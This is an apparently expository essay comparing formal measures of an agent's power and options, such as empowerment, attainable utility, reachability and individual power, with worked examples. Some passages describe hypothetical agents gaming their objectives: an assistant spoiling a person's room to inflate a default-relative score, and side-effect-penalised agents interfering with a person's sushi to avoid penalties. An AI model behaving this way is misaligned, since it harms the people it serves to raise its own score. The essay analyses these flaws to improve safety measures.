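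Expected attainable utility depends on whether goals concern the ticket. If they don't, it stays at 0.667. If each of the 200 states has its own independent uniform reward, each door offers the average of 100 rewards. Two such averages rarely differ by much, so expected attainable utility falls to about 0.516. Empowerment is the same in both cases, because an observer can identify the door equally well.

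The cancellation is exact only when the noise is added to the agent's result. Noise that replaces the result lowers empowerment. In the room with 10% control, the failures raise the entropy of the end state given the action from 0 to 6.40 bits. The overall entropy of the end state can't rise to offset this, because it was already at its maximum of 6.64 bits.

### Luck and control

The lottery room's expected attainable utility is low only because its prizes are no better than average. If the prizes were good under most goals, with each prize's reward drawn evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the rewards behind the two doors still ranged from 0 to 1, the lottery room's expected attainable utility would be 0.9, compared with 0.667 for the two doors. It would be higher even though the agent's choice in the lottery room doesn't affect the outcome.

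POWER leaves out the reward of the current state but still counts the prizes, because they lie one step in the future. A corridor that leads to a single pleasant state would also score 0.9, so randomness isn't needed to get this score. But a lottery's 100 prizes are easier to mistake for options the agent can choose between.

The high score still helps predict behaviour. The lottery room is worth more than the two doors under about 81% of goals drawn this way, so most agents that could choose between the rooms would enter the lottery. The score is misleading only as a measure of what an agent can do once inside.

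### Subtracting a default action

One way to remove luck is to choose a fixed default action a₀, such as always taking the left door, and subtract what it would have earned:

D(s) = average over r of (max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) r(s′) − Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) r(s′))

The "gain over 1/2" for slipping actuators was an example of this, because any fixed action has an average value of 1/2 when rewards are independent and uniform.

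| Room | Expected attainable utility | Value of the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors, ordinary rewards | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Two doors, good rewards | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Lottery, good prizes, no control | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Lottery, good prizes, 10% control | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The subtraction lowers the pure lottery's score to 0, however good its prizes are. But it also makes the score depend on both how much is at stake and how much control the agent has, so two reliable doors to good states score a fifth as much as two reliable doors to ordinary states.

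The choice of default also matters, even when the room is the same. Suppose the agent can also stay in the two-door room, and staying earns 0 under every goal. Expected attainable utility is still 0.667. It exceeds the default's expected utility by 0.167 if the default is the left door, and by 0.667 if the default is to stay.

This dependence becomes a hazard if an assistant is rewarded for raising the difference. Suppose staying in the room is the default and earns 0.5 under every goal. A person in the room then has an expected attainable utility of 0.708 and a difference of 0.208. If the assistant takes away this useful option by making the room unbearable, so that staying earns 0, the person's expected attainable utility falls to 0.667, but the difference more than triples, also to 0.667.

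Using the fixed action that is best on average as the default would prevent this trick, because the difference would then fall from 0.208 to 0.167 when the assistant spoils the room. However, this version doesn't count choices on which all goals agree. If one door leads to safety, worth 1 under every goal, and the other to disaster, worth 0, then always choosing safety is already optimal, so the difference is 0 even though the agent's choice decides the outcome.

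Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid a default action by comparing success under pursuit with success by chance. They take the probability p that a person achieves the goal they are pursuing, and the probability q that the result would satisfy a goal picked at random from the candidates. The relative entropy between the two rates is a lower bound on goal revelation:

d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

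If 90 of the 100 lottery states satisfy each of ten goals, a person in the lottery room succeeds at a rate of 0.9, but so would someone with a randomly chosen goal, so the score is 0. With two doors and one goal behind each, the rates are 1 and 0.5, and the score is 1 bit.

This score can be positive whether pursuit does better or worse than chance. A person who never achieves the goal they pursue, but whose results satisfy half of the ten candidate goals on average, would also score 1 bit. The score therefore has to be read alongside the two rates, which can be estimated from records of people using a system if the records show which goal each person pursued and which goals the result satisfied. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the score for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement.

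### Scoring the spread of end states

The difference between luck and control matters for assistants that try to help a person without knowing the person's goal. Such an assistant could try to increase the person's power, but measuring power by channel capacity takes a lot of computation, so some early methods scored how varied the person's end states were instead.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added an estimate of a person's empowerment to the reward of the assistant helping them. The estimate came from sampled outcomes instead of a computed channel capacity. In a gridworld where the assistant moved heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way, it was the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. For continuous tasks, it was the variance of the final states reached by random action sequences. In the game Lunar Lander, this was the variance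 of the lander's final position over ten random runs.

The variance method adapts a counting method designed for deterministic worlds, from Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Their agent sampled 1,000 random 15-step action sequences in a world of blocks and counted the places where it could end up. In a deterministic world, an agent that reaches a state once can reach it reliably, so the count can err only by missing states. In a random world, the count can also include states that the agent reached by chance and cannot reach reliably. A thousand samples from the pure lottery room would find almost all of its 100 states and give an estimate of about 6.64 bits, although the true empowerment is 0.

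Variance has the same problem. The law of total variance splits the spread of end states into two parts:

Var(S′) = Var(E[S′ | A]) + E[Var(S′ | A)]

The variance of the outcome is the spread between the average results of different actions plus the spread that remains when the action is fixed, which is due to chance. A variance score includes both parts, whereas mutual information subtracts the entropy due to chance. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two doors, which lead to positions −1 and +1, the variance is 1. If every action instead draws a position uniformly from the whole numbers −5 to 5, the variance is 10, even though the agent has no control.

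Noise of equal size in every state would add the same amount to every score, so it would not change the ranking. Du and colleagues state that their proxy assumes noise that is uniform in this way and small compared with the effects of actions. They list the proxy's sensitivity to noise that varies between states as a limitation.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader. They proposed three measures, all based on how the leader actually behaves:

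- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might occupy after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In the pure lottery room, discrete choice is 100 and entropic choice is 6.64 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues relate entropic choice to empowerment. If actions are chosen as the leader would choose them, the mutual information between action and outcome is entropic choice minus H(S′ | A), so mutual information and entropic choice are equal in a deterministic world. In the lottery room, H(S′ | A) is also 6.64 bits, and subtracting it gives a mutual information of zero. Entropic choice stays high because it omits this term.

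Franzmeyer and colleagues condition the entropy on the helper's actions, because the helper shares a world with the leader and could otherwise inflate the entropy by varying its own behaviour. This removes the variety that comes from the helper, but variety that comes from chance still counts as the leader's choice.

Immediate choice doesn't count the lottery's draw, but it relies on the assumption that different actions lead to different states. It measures only the leader's habits, so a leader who picks at random among 100 useless buttons would score 6.64 bits, while a leader who always takes the left of two working doors would score 0.

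These shortcuts are practical because the helper can estimate the entropy of the leader's states by watching, whereas computing the leader's empowerment requires knowing the available actions and a simulator to try them in. But the shortcuts could reward the wrong kind of help. Suppose a person has one working door, and a helper can either unlock a second or install a device that sends the person to one of four rooms at random, whichever door they choose. If the person uses both doors equally often, unlocking the second gives an entropic choice of 1 bit and the device gives 2 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit with the second door and 0 with the device.

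Salge and colleagues point out that an agent maximising its own empowerment would tend to avoid a source of noise, because it would predict less influence there. They add that a state may seem noisy only because the agent hasn't explored it enough, in which case the agent would do better to investigate. An agent maximising the spread of its end states would be drawn to the noise in either case.

The published tests give little evidence about this failure because they included little of the relevant randomness. Du and colleagues varied the goals, the starting positions and the simulated pilots, one of which took a wrong action 30% of the time, but they don't report random transitions in the worlds. Their methods did well in these tests. When blocks surrounded the simulated person in the middle of the grid, the person reached the goal in every trial with either estimate, but in half of the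 trials when the assistant tried to infer the goal from all possible squares. In a study with 20 human players of Lunar Lander, adding the variance bonus raised the successful landing rate from 17% to 33%.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran each of their gridworld set-ups ten times and got the same outcome every time. In a foraging game, they used immediate choice and acknowledged that its assumptions might occasionally fail, but found that this did not harm the results. Both sets of experiments support the idea that varied end states are a useful sign of power when actions largely determine what happens, but neither tests it where chance produces the variety.

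Later work on assistance has moved towards measuring the effects of the person's actions more directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that recent methods approximate "effective empowerment", which it says rises with both an agent's control over the environment and the share of states the agent can access. In the lottery room, many states are accessible but the person doesn't control which one occurs, so an approximation must take account of the person's actions to exclude chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Myers and colleagues that does this by using learned representations to maximise the influence of a person's actions on future states. A lottery whose outcome doesn't depend on those actions should add nothing to such a score.

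Measuring influence still doesn't show whether the person gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues object that empowerment can count control over things that no goal concerns, and controls that deliver the wrong results. They argue that both objections can apply to this line of work too. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* scores goal attainment instead, but luck then becomes a problem again, because a goal that the lottery usually satisfies counts as one the person can attain.

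## Does "reachable" mean possible, likely or certain?

The lottery room had a reachability of 100 because support reachability gives a one-in-a-hundred outcome the same weight as an outcome that the agent can choose. Other definitions of reachability take the odds into account. Let N be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state s to a target state g, with N infinite if the agent never arrives. "Reachable" can then mean four things:

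| Notion | Definition |
|---|---|
| Possible | P(N < ∞) > 0 for some policy π |
| Highest probability of ever arriving | R₁(s, g) = max over π of P(N < ∞) |
| Discounted reachability | R_γ(s, g) = max over π of E[γᴺ], with γ between 0 and 1 |
| Certain | R₁(s, g) = 1 |

In the "possible" sense, g is reachable if the agent has a nonzero probability of ever reaching it, which is support reachability without a time limit. R₁ is the probability that an agent with unlimited time reaches g. In R_γ, reaching g after N steps counts as γ^N, and never reaching it counts as 0.

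*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses R₁ and R_γ to penalise an agent for needless damage, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Both measures take likelihood into account, unlike a plain count of reachable states.

Discounted reachability is also a kind of attainable utility, since R_γ is the optimal value of a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival at g and 0 otherwise. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from this fact. In the basic version of its method, an agent receives a bonus for its average R_γ over all possible target states, which gives it a reason to keep future tasks achievable.

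### Trying again

Suppose a train driver can keep trying to open the points at the entrance to a siding, once per step, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after 10 attempts and 0.90 after 22. It approaches 1 as n grows, so R₁ = 1 and the siding is reachable with certainty.

For discounted reachability, call the unknown value x. After one step, the driver is either in the siding or back at the start, so

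x = γ(0.1 + 0.9x), which gives x = 0.1γ/(1 − 0.9γ)

With γ = 0.9 this is 0.474. The table compares it with other ways into the siding.

| Way into the siding | Possible? | R₁ | R_γ at γ = 0.9 | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which works one time in ten | Yes | 0.1 | 0.090 | No |
| Unlimited attempts, each working one time in ten | Yes | 1 | 0.474 | Yes |
| Reliable track, 1 step long | Yes | 1 | 0.900 | Yes |
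| Reliable track, 10 steps long | Yes | 1 | 0.349 | Yes |

R₁ is the same for the faulty points as for a reliable track, because a failure only delays the driver. It also wouldn't reflect the damage done by the whisky cell, which is again only a delay. On a finite grid without traps, a drunk agent eventually gets to the gold, so R₁ for the gold is 1 before and after drinking.

R_γ does reflect the damage, but it combines delay and uncertainty into one score. A reliable seven-step track scores 0.478, a single attempt that works 53% of the time scores 0.477, and the driver who keeps trying at the faulty points scores 0.474. R_γ is also higher for an uncertain delay than for a fixed one with the same average. The driver needs ten attempts on average but still scores higher than the ten-step track, which scores 0.349, because arriving early raises the score more than arriving equally late lowers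 it.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper suggests a way to choose γ by reading it as the probability that the task continues after each step. On that reading, 0.474 is the driver's chance of getting into the siding before a shutdown, if the chance of a shutdown is one in ten at each step. If it were one in a hundred, the figure would be 0.908.

### Certain to arrive, with no control

A circular railway has ten stations. At every step, the train moves to the next station clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, and the lever in the cab has no effect.

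Nine moves in a row in a given direction would take the train through all the other stations, which has probability 1/2⁹, or 1/512. From any station, the train therefore has at least a 1/512 chance of visiting any other given station in the next nine moves. The probability that it misses that station in k consecutive blocks of nine moves is at most (511/512)ᵏ, which shrinks to 0 as k grows. So R₁ = 1 for all ten stations, as it would be for a driver who could choose the direction of every move. Empowerment is 0 at every horizon.

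A single draw in the lottery room doesn't inflate R₁ in this way. Its 100 outcomes are mutually exclusive, so without any influence their probabilities add up to 1, the same total as for a dead end. But the train can visit both station 3 and station 7 at different times, so the probabilities of visiting each station can add up to more than 1. A train that circles on a fixed timetable would give the same result without any randomness. Chance makes the problem more common, though, because undirected wandering will often cover all of a finite world without traps.

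Discounting reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.9, R_γ summed over the ten stations is 4.28 for the passenger on the random train and 7.78 for a driver with full control. But a driver with full control of a circular railway with only four stations would score 3.61, less than the passenger.

The "first-outcome" goals that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define would distinguish the passenger from the driver in this case. Such a goal counts as attained only if the person reaches its target before any other target on the list. Suppose the list holds two stations, one on each side of the train. The passenger's probabilities of attaining the two goals add up to 1, while the driver's add up to 2. But a driver who has to pass through one target to reach another fails at the second. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present these goals as a device for analysis and don't claim that people care about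 the order of outcomes.

Measuring reachability under random behaviour doesn't distinguish the two railways. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function of the state to rise, on average, as time passes under a random policy. They took the difference in this function between two states as the reachability of one from the other. On the circular railway every move is as likely as its reverse, so the function should be flat and all differences zero. A driver who steers at random moves just as the uncontrolled train does, so the controlled railway gets the same score. This suits their purpose of detecting irreversible changes, since neither railway has any.

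### From single goals to individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham combine the probabilities of attaining many goals into one score, which they call individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person in state s attains goal g if they pursue it. It uses a model of how the person would behave, including their mistakes, whereas R_γ assumes the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much an unreliable goal counts.

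Suppose a person can attain three goals with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and ignore discounting.

| Exponent ζ | Sum | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 1.26 | 0.33 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

As the exponent goes from one extreme to the other, the sum changes from the number of goals that are possible to reach (the loosest meaning of "reachable") to the number that are certain to be reached (the strictest).

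Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they want a measure of power to meet. The score should not depend on the names of goals, should rise with each C, should treat each goal independently of the others, and should stay the same when someone adds an unattainable goal to the list. These conditions imply that the score depends on a sum of f(C), where f is increasing and f(0) = 0. Heitzig and Potham also require that discounting every goal equally never changes a ranking, so f(C) must be a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that the scores of two unconnected situations add up.

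None of this determines the exponent, which depends on a condition called reliability preference. Under this condition, moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. In the example, moving 0.1 from the third goal to the second gives probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. With an exponent of 1, the sum stays at 1.6. With an exponent of 2, it rises from 1.26 to 1.36, and with an exponent of 1/2, it falls from 2.02 to 1.77. The condition requires a rise, so the exponent must be greater than 1.

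### Is reliability worth a premium?

To illustrate the condition, Heitzig and Potham say that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Suppose the two tosses lead to four different outcomes, two for each toss. The second person can then attain any one of the four with probability 0.5.

| Measure | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
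|---|---|---|
| Support reachability | 2 | 4 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected attainable utility | 0.667 | 0.617 |

An exponent of 1 gives a tie, and so does empowerment, because the outcome always shows which toss the person chose. Expected attainable utility ranks certainty higher, as Heitzig and Potham do, because a person who cares about one outcome of a toss gets the other outcome half the time.

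If a measure of power should exclude luck, its exponent ζ should be at least 1. When chance picks one of k outcomes with equal probability and the person has no influence, the sum is k × (1/k)^ζ. With an exponent of 1/2, the lottery room (k = 100) would score 10, the same as ten options that always work. With an exponent of 1, the sum is 1 for any k, so chance over exclusive outcomes adds nothing, and excluding luck gives no reason to raise the exponent further.

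There is also a case against exponents above 1. If a person is equally likely to hold any of N goals, their chance of getting what they want is the sum with an exponent of 1, divided by N. Higher exponents can give a higher sum to a situation in which that chance is lower. Suppose there are two goals, and one person is certain to attain the first and unable to attain the second. Their chance of success is 0.5, and their sum with an exponent of 2 is 1. Another person can attain either goal with probability 0.7, so their chance of success is 0.7, but their sum is 0.98. With the same exponent, a hundred goals that each have a 0.1 chance of success count the same as one certain goal. Every exponent above 1 produces some reversal like the one between these two people.

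The best argument for the premium is its effect on a robot that uses the score to make decisions. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that chooses how many options k to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The person picks the intended option with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about 19 options, and the person would pick the right one 53% of the time. As ζ approaches 1, the best number grows without limit. With ζ = 1, the robot would prefer offering 100 options to offering 19, even though the person would pick the right one from 100 only 17% of the time. So when people make mistakes, a small premium on reliability keeps the robot from offering them too many choices.

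The choice of 2 as the exponent has weaker support. Heitzig and Potham argue for it from symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain scores log₂ k, and a person facing one inevitable outcome scores 0. If chance alone determines which of the k outcomes happens, they suggest that the score should be as far below zero as the first person's is above it, which requires an exponent of 2. The lottery room would then score −6.64 bits. But a negative score is possible only if the list of goals leaves out the person's present state. In their main definition, every state belongs to some goal, so the present state always adds 1 to the sum and the score can't be negative. Under that definition, the lottery room scores 0.014 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, allow an exponent of 1 and use it in their simulations.

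No exponent solves the circular railway problem, because 1 to any power is 1. Heitzig and Potham assume that no state ever recurs, so the example needs a clock and a closing time. If the railway closes after 100 steps, the random train still visits the opposite station with probability 0.99 and the nearer ones with higher probability. With little discounting, a passenger whose goals are to visit the stations would score close to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The premium penalises unreliable outcomes but doesn't measure whether the passenger influenced the reliable ones.

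### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Krakovna and colleagues didn't need an absolute measure of power, because they wanted to know only what an agent had taken away. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state S with a baseline state S′:

d(S, S′) = Σ max(R(S′, g) − R(S, g), 0), summed over all states g

R can be R₁ or R_γ. Suppose an agent damages reliable points so that they open only one time in ten. With R₁, the siding contributes 0 to the penalty, because the agent can keep trying the points until they open. With R_γ at γ = 0.9, it contributes 0.900 − 0.474 = 0.426.

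Because the formula discards negative differences, an agent can't make up for closing off one state by opening another. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment would allow this kind of trade. In their example, an agent's empowerment could stay the same after it replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase.

The choice of baseline determines whether the agent is penalized for events it didn't cause. The simplest baseline is the starting state. If a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, that state will soon become unreachable unless the agent intervenes, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if nobody had deployed the agent. The person has eaten the sushi in that state too, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving them alone.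 In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld test, agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt. Agents with the inaction baseline left it there, except in a small fraction of runs in which the agent using relative reachability pushed it off by accident.

In that test, the belt moved one cell after every action and the person always ate the sushi when it reached the end, so the result doesn't show what happens when the event is random. Suppose the person eats the sushi with probability q. While the sushi is there, the agent can reach both a state with sushi and a state without it. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can reach only states without sushi. The penalty is 1 if the sushi is gone in the real world but still there in the baseline, and 0 otherwise.

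The expected penalty for an agent that leaves the person alone depends on how the baseline treats chance. A simulator could make a fresh random draw for the baseline or assume the person makes the same decision in both worlds.

| Probability that the person eats | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline, fresh draw | Inaction baseline, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
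| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the sushi away reduces the penalty to 0 in every row, so any positive entry gives the agent a reason to interfere. With a fresh draw, the expected penalty is q(1 − q). This is 0 for an inevitable event, as in the gridworld, but for a rare event it is almost as large as with the starting-state baseline. The differences between the two worlds don't cancel out over many runs, because the agent is penalized when its world is unluckier than the baseline but gets no credit when its world is luckier. Averaging the baseline over many simulated runs gives the same expected penalty. If q is 0.1, the agent is penalized 0.9 in one run out of ten, an average of 0.09.

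The phrase "the state the world would be in" suggests that the person should make the same decision in both worlds. But a Markov decision process gives only the probabilities of the next state, which don't determine how a particular chance event would have turned out if the agent had acted differently. That requires a more detailed causal model. Rahaman and colleagues object that the baseline depends on counterfactual reasoning and a known causal model, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had written that it needs a simulator but might not need a full causal model. The objection is a good one for random events, though a simulator is enough for deterministic ones.

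In their 2020 follow-up, Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an interference incentive if it could earn a larger bonus for future tasks by departing from the default behaviour. To remove this incentive, they give the agent credit for a future task only if it could also complete the task from the baseline state. They prove that this works in deterministic environments, but their algorithm draws the baseline's transitions separately from the agent's. If the person eats the sushi one time in ten, the sushi is still there in both worlds with probability 0.81 when the agent leaves it alone, and 0.9 when the agent takes it away. The agent therefore earns more for tasks involving sushi if it interferes.

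Restarting the baseline at every step would reduce this effect. The agent would then be compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing for one step from its previous state, so a random loss would be penalized once and afterwards appear in both the baseline and the actual state. But restarting can also make damage the agent caused part of the baseline. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Simulating the future can penalize the agent for the vase when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close it. A baseline that runs from the start of the task avoids this problem because the agent never opens the door in that baseline.

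## Does channel capacity count outcomes that an agent can select?

Descriptions of empowerment often include the word "reliably". In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra say their algorithm maximises "the number of different states an agent can reliably reach". They measure this by the mutual information between the agent's options (policies with a rule for when to stop) and the states where those options end. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as how much an agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. Two later papers on skill learning, *IR-VIC* (2019) and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), use similar wording.

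An agent with 3 bits of empowerment in a deterministic world can bring about whichever of eight end states it wants. If the world is random, however, an agent can have high empowerment without being able to select any single outcome with confidence.

### The noisy typewriter

A noisy typewriter has 26 keys. Each key prints its own letter half the time and the next letter of the alphabet the other half, with A following Z. If the typist presses all the keys equally often, the 26 letters are equally likely, and their entropy is log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. An observer who knows which key the typist pressed still has two equally likely letters to choose between, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. By symmetry, no other mix of keys does better, so

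C = log₂ 26 − 1 = log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits

An agent with 13 options that always work has this same empowerment. But a typist who wants a Q gets one at most half the time, by pressing Q or P, and the same is true of every other letter.

The typist can reliably select one of 13 pairs of letters, AB, CD, EF, ..., YZ, by pressing only A, C, E and so on up to Y. Chance decides which letter of the pair appears. The pairs never overlap, so an observer who sees a C or a D knows that the typist pressed C.

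The typist can guarantee 26 different pairs of letters, one for each key. Pressing A guarantees an A or a B, pressing B guarantees a B or a C, and so on. Capacity is log₂ 13, not log₂ 26, because the pairs overlap, and a printed B could have come from either the A key or the B key. Capacity therefore measures how many different effects an observer could distinguish, rather than how many outcomes the typist can guarantee.

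Gregor and colleagues describe empowerment more accurately when they explain their algorithm's reward, calling it essentially the logarithm of the number of regions of similar options. Options are similar if the final state isn't enough to tell which one the agent used. On the typewriter, seeing a letter raises the probability of each of the two keys that could have printed it from 1/26 to 1/2, a factor of 13, and the capacity is the logarithm of 13.

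Expected attainable utility depends on whether goals distinguish the letters within a pair. If the two letters in each pair (A and B, C and D, and so on) always have the same reward, the typewriter is as good as 13 reliable options, and its expected attainable utility is 13/14, or 0.929. If all 26 letters have independent uniform rewards, each key offers the average of two neighbouring rewards, and the expected value of the best average is about 0.869. This is between the values for six reliable letters (0.857) and seven (0.875), although the typewriter's empowerment equals that of 13 reliable letters.

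### Noise that each action keeps to itself

The two-door room with the numbered ticket is a more extreme case. Its noise is private, meaning that each action has its own set of random results, whereas a slip gives one action the result of another.

The table shows results for different numbers of tickets per door, where each ticket is a state behind that door. With 100 tickets, empowerment stayed at 1 bit, but expected attainable utility fell to 0.516 when each door-ticket pair had an independent reward.

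| States behind each door | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Highest probability of attaining a given state | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.516 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.502 |

With m states behind each door, the agent chooses between two averages of m rewards. Each average has a standard deviation of 1/√(12m), and the better of the two exceeds 1/2 by about 0.163/√m on average. Multiplying the number of states by 100 therefore divides the value of the choice by about ten.

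Gregor and colleagues write that an agent should make its final states as diverse as possible while controlling where each option ends as precisely as possible. Private noise, like the lottery's draw, increases the diversity by exactly as much as it reduces the precision.

### How finely to divide the states

The fall in utility depends on how the analyst describes the world. An analyst who ignored the ticket number would get 0.667 for the same doors.

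Ji and colleagues remove this dependence by making rewards vary more when states are divided more finely. They give each state s a share b(s) of a reference distribution and draw its reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/b(s). If all states have equal shares, the variance equals the number of states.

Their example starts with two states, so each reward has variance 2. A skill that leads to these states with probabilities p₁ and p₂ has an expected reward of p₁r₁ + p₂r₂. Across goals, this has variance

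2p₁² + 2p₂²

Now split each state into two equal parts. There are four states, so each reward has variance 4, and the skill reaches them with probabilities p₁/2, p₁/2, p₂/2 and p₂/2. The variance of the expected reward is

4 × (p₁²/4 + p₁²/4 + p₂²/4 + p₂²/4) = 2p₁² + 2p₂²

which is the same as before. If every reward had kept a variance of 1, splitting the states would have halved the variance, from p₁² + p₂² to half of that.

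The same adjustment works for the two doors. Under it, splitting the state behind each door into 100 multiplies the variance of each reward by 100, and averaging over the 100 states divides the variance by 100 again. Choosing the better door is then worth as much as before the split.

Ji and colleagues' lower bound on utility holds only with this scaling. It guarantees an average reward of at least 0.344 for 1 bit of mutual information. With the scaling, the two doors give 0.798, however many states are behind them. With a fixed variance of 1, they would give 0.564/√m, which falls below 0.344 once m, the number of states behind each door, is three or more.

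However, the scaling doesn't remove the effect of private noise from every comparison. Suppose one world contains a room with two reliable doors, each leading to one end state, and a room with two noisy doors, each leading at random to one of 100 end states. If all 202 states have equal shares, their rewards have the same variance, and the choice in the reliable room is worth ten times as much as the choice in the noisy one. To make the rooms equal, the analyst would have to give each noisy state a hundredth of the share of a reliable one. The theorem allows this, since it holds for any reference distribution that gives every state some share, but the analyst would be deciding in advance to treat the 100 states behind each noisy door as parts of a single state.

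That decision is reasonable if no goal depends on the differences between the fragments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. The decision would be a mistake if the tickets were for a prize draw. In that case, an agent with two noisy doors has very little control over the outcomes its goals depend on, and the low score of 0.516 is correct.

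### One attempt or many

"Reliably" has a precise meaning in information theory, where capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit information through a noisy channel. The sender uses the channel many times and adds enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that capacity describes coding over repeated uses, in the limit as the number of uses grows without bound.

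Railway points that slip one time in ten have a capacity of 0.531 bits. A driver delivering one cart has a 10% chance of sending it to the wrong siding, and can't reduce that chance by steering differently. A driver who uses the carts to send a message can reduce errors by repeating each signal. If the driver steers three carts the same way and the receiver goes by the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five carts it falls to 0.9%, but each bit then takes five trips. If the message is long enough, codes that protect many bits together can bring the rate arbitrarily close to 0.531 bits per trip, with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

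Even a perfect code doesn't give the driver control over where the carts go. In a thousand trips, about 100 carts end up in the wrong siding, and the probability that every cart goes where the driver steered it is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The receiver can work out the sequence the driver attempted, even though the carts didn't follow it. As with the typewriter, the driver selects a group of possible results, and which one occurs is random.

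Repetition does help with goals about totals. A driver who wants 800 of 1,000 carts in the left siding can almost always get within 30 of that number. But an agent often faces a situation only once, and then a measure of its power should describe a single attempt. N-step empowerment doesn't change this, because it treats the whole n-action sequence as one use of the channel.

### Choices that never go wrong

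Shannon (1956), in *The zero error capacity of a noisy channel*, defined a stricter kind of capacity as the least upper bound of the rates at which a sender can transmit information with zero probability of error. To do this in a single use of the channel, the sender needs a set of actions in which no two can lead to the same outcome.

The slipping points have a zero-error capacity of 0, because steering left and steering right can both lead to either siding. Longer messages don't help, since any sequence of steering choices could produce any sequence of sidings. The typewriter's zero-error capacity is 3.70 bits, the same as its ordinary capacity, because no two of the 13 alternate keys can produce the same letter. For the two doors with private noise, both capacities are also equal, at 1 bit.

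The two kinds of capacity can differ even when neither is zero. Suppose a typewriter has five keys, numbered 0 to 4 in a circle, and each prints its own number or the next one with equal probability. Its ordinary capacity is log₂ 5 − 1 = 1.32 bits, equivalent to 2.5 options. If a single press must identify the key without error, the typist can use only two keys (1 bit), such as 0 and 2, because any third key could print the same number as one of them.

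Choosing between the same two keys on each of two presses gives four messages, but a better set of key pairs gives five. Morrison's *Shannon capacity of the pentagon* lists the pairs 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Any two of these differ by two places around the circle in at least one press, so a reader can always tell from the printed results which pair the typist chose. Five messages in two presses is equivalent to √5 (about 2.24) options per press, or 1.16 bits.

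It wasn't obvious whether longer messages could do better still. According to Kurri (2017), in *On Shannon's Zero Error Capacity of a Graph*, Shannon found the zero-error capacity for every pattern of confusion among five or fewer inputs except this one. Lovász (1979) proved in *On the Shannon capacity of a graph* that √5 is the limit.

| Requirement for the five-key typewriter | Equivalent number of options per press | Bits per press |
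|---|---|---|
| One press, no errors | 2 | 1 |
| Many presses, no errors | 2.24 | 1.16 |
| Many presses, error rate close to zero | 2.5 | 1.32 |

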